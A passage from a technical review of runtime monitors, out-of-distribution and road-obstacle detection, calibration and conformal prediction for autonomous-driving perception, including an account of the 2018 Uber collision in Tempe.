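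Dario and colleagues tried all three on a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach path, which starts three nautical miles out and allows up to ten degrees of roll. The OOD monitor measured four simple image properties (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected any image with an extreme value. The OMS monitor rejected detections whose logits fell outside the range recorded when the detector was right.

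The detector made an error on about 20% of the test images. All figures in the table are shares of the whole test set.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, more than any one or two of them did, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three types complement each other. But the combination also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

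The OMS monitor was the most selective. About 38% of the images it rejected contained an error, against 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor, which is hardly more than the 20% in the test set as a whole. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, because its job is to reject images taken in conditions where the detector is not guaranteed to work. Although the monitors were deliberately simple, Dario and colleagues conclude that they still reduce availability (the share of time the system can be used) too much for safety-critical use.

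### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

The same team then added artificial fog, noise, blur and brightness changes to the test images. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images. The OOD monitor rejected 96% of the detector's errors there, but also 94% of its correct outputs, which in effect switched the detector off. The monitor identified the fog correctly, but its score was based only on the image, so it couldn't show whether the detector could cope with fog.

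The OMS monitor had the opposite problem. In heavy fog, it rejected only 13% of the correct outputs but caught just 27% of the errors. Under the strongest noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of images, the monitor caught 6% of the errors. The noise had disturbed the signals the monitor relied on. Dario and colleagues therefore suggest removing clearly unfamiliar images before the OMS monitor judges the rest.

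In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that the inputs that resemble the training data only partly overlap with the inputs a model handles correctly. A monitor that accepts only familiar inputs can therefore discard correct outputs when the model generalizes to unfamiliar ones, and let errors through when the model fails on familiar ones. Where to draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar is also a matter of choice. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, and no step is obviously the point at which the images became out-of-distribution.

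To test how many classifier errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would miss, Guérin and colleagues simulated one, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. They ran it on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, with two classifiers each. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in over half of the tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were only blurred, brightened or pixelated. A better OOD score would not have helped, since the simulated detector was already perfect. They conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and they found that doing so can change which monitor ranks best.

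They also suggest fitting a monitor only to the training examples that the model gets right. Engineers normally fit it to all the training data, including examples that the model gets wrong (127 of 50,000 for one classifier), so the monitor treats those examples as safe. Leaving them out raised one monitor's average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Unfamiliarity still partly predicts errors. Keser and colleagues took networks trained on images of German streets, applied them to images of Indian streets and ranked the Indian images by familiarity. One network's average overlap between predicted and true regions was 49% on the most familiar quarter of the images, compared with 44% on the full set. However, a car cannot discard three-quarters of its camera images to get this improvement.

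### False alarms when real events are rare

An engineer can't tell from an AUROC how often a car will raise a false alarm, because an AUROC averages over all thresholds and a deployed monitor uses one. Keser and colleagues tested with a threshold common in research, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs and flags the other 5%. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces 1,800 false alarms an hour.

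The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If a fraction π of frames is truly unfamiliar, then

share of alarms that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of unfamiliar frames that the monitor catches and FPR is the share of familiar frames that it flags. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95% of those. In an hour the car meets 3.6 unfamiliar frames, and the monitor flags about 3.4 of them along with the 1,800 familiar ones. About 0.2% of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one familiar frame in 10,500, with no loss in the share of unfamiliar frames caught.

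This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they often contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. If half the test images were unfamiliar, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

A monitor can raise many false alarms even when the event it is meant to detect is common. Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor that reads the lidar detector's internal signals and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user. Their best version had an AUROC of 0.704. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. Since 15% of all frames had a miss, about 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it flagged frames at random. If it caught only half of the misses, it would flag 24% of the frames without one, and about 27% of its alarms would be correct.

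Engineers can also set the threshold at the mean score on familiar validation data plus k standard deviations, as Isaku and colleagues do, with k = 3 as an example. If scores followed a bell curve, k = 3 would flag about 0.13% of familiar frames, or 49 an hour. Real scores often have longer tails, so the true number could be much higher. Whatever the rule, engineers can measure false alarms directly on many hours of ordinary driving, but the share of real events caught is much harder to measure because they have few examples of such events.

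### Pooling evidence over time

An m-out-of-n rule can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when at least m of the last n frames exceed the threshold. If false alarms are independent and affect 5% of frames, the chance that at least two of three frames are false alarms is 0.7%. A two-of-three rule would therefore reduce 1,800 false alarms an hour to about 260, and a three-of-five rule would reduce them to about 42.

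Neighbouring frames are not independent, however, so the real reduction is smaller. The rule also misses events that last only one frame and delays the alarm for longer ones. At ten frames a second, the delay after the first suspicious frame is at least 0.1 seconds for a two-out-of-three rule and at least 0.2 seconds for a three-out-of-five rule.

A longer window can even make alarms less accurate. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitored a driving model that writes out its reasoning, and checked whether the planned path matched that reasoning. On 92 test cases, a two-out-of-three vote caught 76% of the real inconsistencies, and 54% of its alarms were correct. A three-out-of-five vote caught 68%, and 47% of its alarms were correct. Such a model may replan every 100 milliseconds, so some of the older votes probably concerned plans it had already replaced. The difference could also be partly chance,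 because the test included only 25 real inconsistencies.

Votes discard information, because a score far above the threshold counts the same as one just over it. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) adds up the strength of the evidence instead. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, apply it to the errors of a model that forecasts how other road users will move. If ε_t is the forecast error at step t, f is the distribution of errors in familiar scenes and g is the distribution in unfamiliar ones, then

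S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(g(ε_t) / f(ε_t)))

An error that is more typical of unfamiliar scenes raises the sum S_t, and one more typical of familiar scenes lowers it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b. A single bad forecast rarely raises the sum that far, but a run of moderately bad ones does.

Engineers describe such a monitor by its average time between false alarms and its average delay in detecting a real change. A higher b lengthens both. If the errors are independent and f and g are known, the average time to a false alarm is at least exp(b) steps. For no more than one false alarm an hour at ten steps a second, b has to be about ln(36,000), or 10.5. If each step in fog then adds 0.5 to the sum on average, the alarm comes after about 21 steps, or 2.1 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 32 m in that time. That delay may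 be acceptable for fog that lasts half an hour, but it is far too long for a stopped vehicle that the fog hides until the car is 36 m away.

Monitoring forecast errors adds a further delay, because the monitor can compute them only after the other road users have moved. However, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) points out that such a monitor works with any type of forecasting model and needs no access to the model's internals.

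A fixed threshold also works poorly when familiar conditions vary. Guo and Su give the example of driving from a busy city centre to an airport. Forecast errors are large among pedestrians and cyclists and small on the motorway, so a threshold that suits the motorway causes constant alarms in the city, while one that suits the city reacts slowly on the motorway. In three driving datasets, they found that errors fell into a low group and a high group, with between 6% and 42% in the high group, depending on the dataset and the forecasting model. Neither the number of road users nor their speed reliably indicated a switch between the groups, so their method estimates the current group from the error itself and adjusts the threshold to match. Guo and Su report shorter delays and fewer false alarms than with a fixed threshold. However, the method could mistake the start of an unfamiliar scene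 for an ordinary difficult one and raise its threshold when an alarm is needed.

Benchmarks should also measure delay separately, because a detector can rank inputs well and still react late. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors for systems that learn by trial and error, the detector with the highest AUROC took an average of 272 steps to raise its first alarm after a change. Its threshold was the highest score seen on familiar validation data, and many abnormal scores stayed below that until late in the run. When the change was a lag in the system's observations, the detector with the highest AUROC (0.70) took 323 steps. The fastest took 73 steps, but its AUROC was 0.53, so its early alarms were not much better than guesses.

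Yatbaz and colleagues tried to gain time by training their monitor to predict missed objects in advance. The monitor used four frames covering 1.5 seconds. Its AUROC was 0.692 for misses in the current frame and 0.687 for misses 1.5 seconds ahead, so predicting ahead barely reduced performance. Some of this apparent ability to predict misses may come from errors that persist from one frame to the next.

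## Finding obstacles that belong to no trained category

A monitor that scores a whole image can detect that it contains something unfamiliar, but cannot identify which part of the road the planner should avoid. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) make this point in *From Pixel to Mask*, a survey of methods that also locate the unfamiliar object. Such objects include fallen loads and stray animals, which may not belong to any category the car's detector was trained to recognize.

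### Why a detector can ignore a solid object

Engineers train an object detector on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects from a fixed list, such as cars, pedestrians and bicycles. Everything outside the boxes counts as background, so if an image contains an unboxed ladder, training penalizes the detector for reporting it. Ordinary detectors therefore learn not to report objects outside their list, as Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*.

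A detector may also give an unknown object the wrong label. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give the example of a kangaroo, which may not appear in training data from cities. If the detector labels it a pedestrian, the car still detects an obstacle but may predict its movement badly.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how often an ordinary detector misses obstacles outside its trained categories. Even when they counted a box with any label as a success, the detector found only 25.5% of the obstacles in one set of road images and 28.7% in another. Methods that only score the detector's boxes can't find the obstacles it missed.

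### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so engineers can compute the scores from the previous section, such as entropy, for each pixel. They choose a threshold and group neighbouring pixels that score above it into regions, each of which is a possible obstacle.

Typical logits differ between classes, so a value that is normal for a pole may be unusually low for road. One method that Zhao and colleagues review, Standardized Max Logits, corrects for this:

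s = max_c (z_c − μ_c) / σ_c

Here z_c is the pixel's logit for class c, and μ_c and σ_c are the usual mean and standard deviation for that class. A low s marks an unfamiliar pixel. The method also smooths the map and suppresses scores along the borders between regions, where a network's predictions are often uncertain even for ordinary pixels.

### Measuring success

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares methods on two benchmarks. The Obstacle Track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,043 images with 1,709 obstacles, and its camera, lighting and location resemble those of Cityscapes, the usual training set. Both benchmarks count only obstacles on the road.

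Precision and recall here count pixels instead of vehicles. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, or average precision) summarizes both across all thresholds. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

A low FPR95 can still mean many false alarms, because obstacles are small. An average Obstacle Track image has about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 810,000 ordinary road pixels. A method with an FPR95 of 1% would flag about 8,100 ordinary pixels per image, over three times the number of obstacle pixels it detected.

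Pixel measures also favour large objects, so the benchmarks count whole objects too. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the predicted regions, divided by their combined area, exceeds a threshold. A predicted region counts as false if too little of it lies on a real obstacle. With TP obstacles found, FN missed and FP false regions,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The benchmarks average F1 over several overlap thresholds. Suppose a sofa covers 9,500 pixels and a brick covers 500. A method that marks the sofa perfectly but misses the brick has a pixel recall of 95% but an F1 of 0.67.

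Small objects are even harder to detect at a distance. An object w metres wide at distance d spans f × w/d pixels across, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000, debris 30 cm wide and 15 cm high covers 72 pixels at 50 m but only 18 at 100 m. Both benchmarks discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, which Shoeb and colleagues criticize because small debris can be dangerous. This object would fall below the limit beyond about 60 m. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs about 65 m to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², so the benchmarks barely test whether a method would find such debris in time.

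### Training with pasted-in outliers

Outlier exposure gives a network examples of objects outside its trained categories. Engineers cut objects out of everyday photographs, paste them into street scenes, and train the network to make uncertain predictions for those pixels. Shoeb and colleagues tested this on a single network design, and the AUPRC of its entropy score rose from 42.7% to 81.5% on the Obstacle Track and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound. Outlier exposure also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary classes by about two percentage points.

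However, the network may only learn to spot pasted objects. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that such training trains the network to detect odd textures, whereas a traffic cone in the middle of a lane is a hazard with a familiar texture. They therefore moved ordinary street objects into the road in more than 6,000 training images. Their model reached an average precision of 96.6% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's other track, where anomalies are larger and can appear anywhere in the scene. On the Obstacle Track it reached 90.6%, below several older methods. It also did poorly on another set of very small, isolated obstacles, which Mu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the layout of the scene.

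Ilyas and colleagues adapted the idea to detectors that draw boxes around objects. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, then used an image generator to paint these into real scenes, on empty road or in place of known objects. A second model checked the results, because the generator sometimes painted nothing or replaced a car with another car. They then trained the detector with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

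On the Obstacle Track images, the detector found 85.2% of the obstacles, up from 25.5%, but about half of its 945 boxes were false. On LostAndFound, it found 64.6% of the obstacles, and two-thirds of its boxes were false.

Twenty of the painted categories also occurred in the test images, so Ilyas and colleagues repeated the training without them. One detector lost at most 1.5 points of average precision. Another lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost 4.1 when they removed 20 unrelated categories instead. The variety of the outliers therefore seems to matter more than whether they match the test objects.

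### Regions that no class claims

Mask-based networks such as Mask2Former divide the image into regions before naming them. The network produces N masks, each with its own class probabilities. If m_i is the strength of mask i at a pixel and p_i(k) is the probability that the mask shows class k, the pixel's score for that class is

q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) × m_i

A method called RbA ("rejected by all") then computes

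RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

Unlike softmax probabilities, the class scores q_k do not have to add to one, so all of them can be low at once. Suppose a road mask has a strength of 0.98 at one pixel and a 0.97 probability of being road. If no other mask is active there, q for road is 0.95 and the RbA score is −0.74. On a mattress, the road mask might have a strength of only 0.1, which gives an RbA score of −0.10. This higher score marks the mattress as an object that belongs to no known class.

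The table shows some of the results that Shoeb and colleagues collected. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Obstacle Track AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of models | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 2.7 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| JSRNet (learns how roads look) | 28.1 | 28.9 | 11.0 | 74.2 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
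| Maximized Entropy (outliers) | 85.1 | 0.8 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
| PixOOD (foundation-model features) | 88.9 | 0.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| RbA (masks and outliers) | 95.1 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| LR (segments and outliers) | 92.0 | 0.2 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 72.6 |

The ensemble did worst, although disagreement between models is a standard measure of uncertainty. Shoeb and colleagues attribute this to the overconfidence of networks trained only on known classes.

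RbA has the highest AUPRC on the Obstacle Track, but LR is much better at finding whole objects. LR scores complete segments from Segment Anything, a foundation model that outlines objects. LR's FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound probably comes from obstacles that received no segment. If these make up more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, the only way to catch 95% is to flag every pixel.

### Changed conditions and the best recent results

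JSRNet's AUPRC falls from 74.2% on LostAndFound to 28.1% on the Obstacle Track, where snow and darkness make the road itself look unfamiliar. The two benchmarks also differ in their roads and obstacles, so these conditions may not explain the whole drop.

In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison using a newer benchmark, ISSU. They tested methods on the same kinds of obstacle after training on either ISSU's own images or Cityscapes. On still images, RbA's FPR95 was 1.7% after training on ISSU and 68.9% after training on Cityscapes, while SAFe's rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

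SAFe takes features from a frozen foundation model and learns how probable each feature is for each known class. It gives improbable features high anomaly scores. The third version of Segment Anything then groups the pixels into segments, and SAFe averages the scores over each segment. SAFe also suppresses any area that the model identifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky.

SAFe reached an average precision of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04% on the Obstacle Track, the best result reported there in 2026. RbA's average precision was only slightly lower, at 95.1%, which suggests that the benchmark has little room left to separate the best methods. SAFe's larger advance is that it needs no pasted-in outliers. PixOOD, the best method without them in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, scored 88.9%.

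SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car travelling at 15 m/s would cover about 115 m. Grouping and suppression can also hide small obstacles. On one set of small obstacles, these steps raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3% but increased the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) from 2.5% to 11.0%.

Choosing a threshold is another problem in using any of these methods on a car. Shoeb and colleagues note that the Obstacle Track's object scores use the threshold that works best on the labelled test pixels. Engineers seldom have enough labelled examples of unknown obstacles to choose a threshold that way.

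### Using language to recognize the unknown

Open-vocabulary detectors search an image for whatever a text prompt describes, so their list of classes is not fixed. Grounding DINO, without special training, scored an average precision of 48.5% for boxes on the Obstacle Track images, compared with 57.6% for the best detector that Ilyas and colleagues trained with painted-in objects. (Scores for boxes and scores for pixels are not comparable.)

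Nobody can name an unexpected object in advance, so prompts for finding one have to be general, and results depend on their wording. When Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned Grounding DINO, changing the name of the extra class from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised the model's score on one test set from 21.4% to 26.9% but lowered it on LostAndFound from 27.4% to 25.7%.

Language can instead help to rule out familiar objects. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) fill in the outline of the road mask that Mask2Former produces to find holes, which may be obstacles. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares each hole with descriptions of 19 known classes. If CLIP is at least about 80% confident in one of them, the system treats the object as familiar. Otherwise, it marks the object as an anomaly. The method needs no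 retraining, but it could miss an obstacle at the road's edge, which may leave a notch in the outline instead of a hole.

Better matching between images and text does not always help a system find more obstacles. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points in AUPRC over the earlier Mask2Anomaly method on SegmentMeIfYouCan's general anomaly track, but on the Obstacle Track, F1 rose only from 69.8% to 70.1%.

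### Detecting occupied space

A car can also avoid an object without recognizing it, provided it knows that the space is occupied. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and estimates the probability p that each contains something solid. A lidar echo from a cell raises the estimate, and a pulse that passes through the cell lowers it:

new p / (1 − new p) = r × p / (1 − p)

Here r is how many times more likely the measurement is if the cell is occupied than if it is empty. If p starts at 0.5 and each echo has an r of 3, one echo raises p to 0.75 and three independent echoes raise it to 0.96. Software then removes the ground and groups neighbouring occupied cells into objects, and none of these steps requires a class label.

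Lidar can also miss small objects. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 17 cm apart at 50 m, so debris 15 cm high can fit between them. Li and colleagues list sparse and incomplete scans among the main difficulties of finding unknown objects in three-dimensional data.

Kerbs and bushes also occupy space, so a car needs some way to pick out the hazards. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) scores how unfamiliar each lidar point is, using images from eight cameras as context. It runs at 21.8 frames per second, which is fast enough for a car. The 1,960 test scans contained 194 million points within 50 m, of which only 87,499 lay on unexpected objects. Compared with an earlier lidar-only method, ReinSeg raised average precision from 27.5% to 35.7%. It also cut the share of ordinary points wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of unexpected points (FPR95)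 from 34.9% to 10.6%. At that threshold, it still flags about 10,500 ordinary points per scan, along with about 42 points on unexpected objects.

### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 20 m/s (45 mph) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had labelled her.

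| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
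| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software normally used an object's past positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the label changed. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would probably follow their lane. None of these predictions fitted a woman walking across the road. The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

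Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 42 m, or just over two seconds of travel at that speed. The car still had room to stop when the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, but it no longer did by the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact.

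The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the human operator to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 m during the delay, and the system gave the operator no alert until it ended. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

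The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

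Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised system would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Tracking an object without naming it

A tracker needs an object's past positions to estimate its speed. Suppose each position measurement has a typical error of 0.2 m. Two measurements taken 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with an error of about 2.8 m/s, twice a normal walking pace. If they are taken one second apart, the error falls to about 0.28 m/s. A tracker that discards past positions whenever an object's label changes may never measure a pedestrian's speed well enough to predict where she is going.

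A safer design tracks the solid object first and treats its label as one uncertain property of that track. If an object is 6 m to the side of the car's path and approaches it at 1.5 m/s, it will arrive in four seconds, whether it is a cyclist or a kangaroo. The tracker can make this forecast even if the label changes in every frame. Tracking also helps with methods that examine images one at a time, because these methods produce obstacle maps that are inconsistent from frame to frame, as Karthik and Georgescu note in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*.

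A tracker that ignores labels may make a car brake for harmless things. A drifting plastic bag, a cloud of steam or spray from a lorry can all produce lidar echoes, and without labels the tracker is less able to filter them out. A second sensor can remove some of these false alarms without waiting for several frames. Radar, for example, gets little or no echo from an empty plastic bag. But it may get only a weak echo from a fallen tree branch, so the car cannot safely ignore every object that radar misses.

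Labels remain useful for deciding how to respond to an object. Shoeb and colleagues point out that an animal calls for a different response from lost cargo because it may move. They found little research on how detecting unknown objects affects planning, so benchmark scores alone cannot show how many collisions these methods would prevent or how much needless braking they would cause.

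## Error bounds that adjust as conditions change

A forecast of where a pedestrian will be in one second is of limited use to a planner without an estimate of its possible error. The scores described earlier only rank inputs by reliability. To set how much room to leave, a planner needs a number with a fixed meaning, such as a probability that matches how often the model is right or a distance that the forecast error will rarely exceed.

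### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, give the example of predictions made with 80% confidence, which should be correct about 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N predictions into bins by confidence and compute

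ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m is the share that are correct and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 300 boxes with an average confidence of 0.3, of which 90 are correct. The gap is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is only 0.05, even though the detector is badly overconfident about the boxes a planner is most likely to act on.

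ECE also leaves out every object the detector missed. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, all trained on clear daytime images, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. One detector, YOLO11m, found 55% of pedestrians in clear daylight but only 36% at night, and its mean average precision fell from 0.68 to 0.32. Its ECE improved slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014, so its confidence scores were still accurate for the boxes it reported.

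Two other designs did become less calibrated. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. DETR was inaccurate even in clear weather, so it may have been trained with unsuitable settings.

Most research on calibration under shift concerns image classifiers. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison. Hekler and colleagues later found that older networks were more overconfident on unfamiliar images, as earlier work had reported, but that newer ones such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on familiar images. On a newly collected set of photographs, the older networks' expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which partly offset the newer networks'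 initial underconfidence.

Engineers can correct a network's confidence after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With logits of 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.88; a T of 2 lowers it to 0.73, and a T below one would raise it. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. But engineers choose T on familiar data, and the correction can make calibration worse on other data. At the two heaviest levels of image corruption, the ECE of EVA, another new network, was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

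Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. These included wildlife photographs and mammograms, but none involved driving. Models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. However, changes that helped on shifted data often worsened calibration on familiar data.

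### Split conformal prediction

None of these corrections guarantees an error rate. Conformal prediction does, under one assumption. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s, and the fastest version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained model and a set of examples that played no part in its training. Engineers run the model on those examples, record its errors and sort them from smallest to largest. With n errors and an allowed miss rate of α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

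k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 past errors and a 10% miss rate, the system uses the 90th smallest error as its bound. If that error is 0.6 m, the system draws a circle with a 0.6 m radius around each forecast position. For a classifier, the same procedure gives a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or post". Some robots ask a person for help when the set contains more than one label.

The guarantee requires the 99 old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, and it falls within the bound in 90 of those ranks. Coverage, the share of cases in which the circle contains the true position, is therefore at least 90%. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, although a poor model produces a wide circle.

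That 90% is an average over possible sets of past errors as well as over new cases. With only 99 errors, coverage varies from set to set by about three percentage points either way. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a stricter rule that allows for this variation. With 99 independent errors, choosing the 95th smallest instead of the 90th would give at least 90% coverage for more than 95% of such sets. Independence is a strong assumption in driving because consecutive frames are so alike.

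### How fog breaks the guarantee

Suppose all 99 errors come from clear weather and the car then drives into fog. The new error tends to be larger than the old ones, so it no longer has an equal chance of taking each rank. If 35% of the errors in fog exceed 0.6 m, coverage falls to 65%. The circle stays the same size, and the planner still treats it as a 90% bound.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured a loss of this kind in an object detector. They used conformal risk control, which extends the method from single errors to an average loss, here the share of objects missed in each image. It selects the highest confidence threshold τ for which

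(n × R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share missed on n calibration images. The extra 1 treats the next image as a complete failure. Taylor and colleagues allowed the detector to miss 20% of objects.

On real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. On a second dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for each condition brought the miss rate within the allowed limit, but at night this produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a planner to treat each one as an obstacle.

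Separate calibration also requires the car to identify the current condition, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. No threshold could achieve a very low miss rate either, because the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects even at its most permissive setting.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

A system can instead adjust its bound according to its recent misses, without identifying the weather. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target miss rate α fixed but select each bound with a working value, α(t), which they update after every forecast:

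α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the bound and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045, which widens the next bound. A hit raises it by 0.005, which narrows the bound slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α(t) holds steady only when one forecast in ten misses.

The table shows what happens after a run of misses if the system selects its bound from 99 stored errors and α(t) starts at 0.1.

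| Misses in a row | α(t) | Next bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 90th smallest error |
| 1 | 0.055 | 95th smallest error |
| 2 | 0.010 | 99th smallest (the largest) |
| 3 | −0.035 | Infinite |

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts,

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ × (Tα − number of misses)

The working value cannot drift far. If it falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite, so the next forecast must be a hit and the value rises. If it exceeds one, the bound excludes everything, so the next forecast must be a miss and the value falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and rearranging the equation gives

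|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19/T. After 1,900 forecasts, which take just over three minutes at ten a second, the miss rate is certain to be within one percentage point of 10%. This holds in any weather, because the proof makes no assumption about where the data come from.

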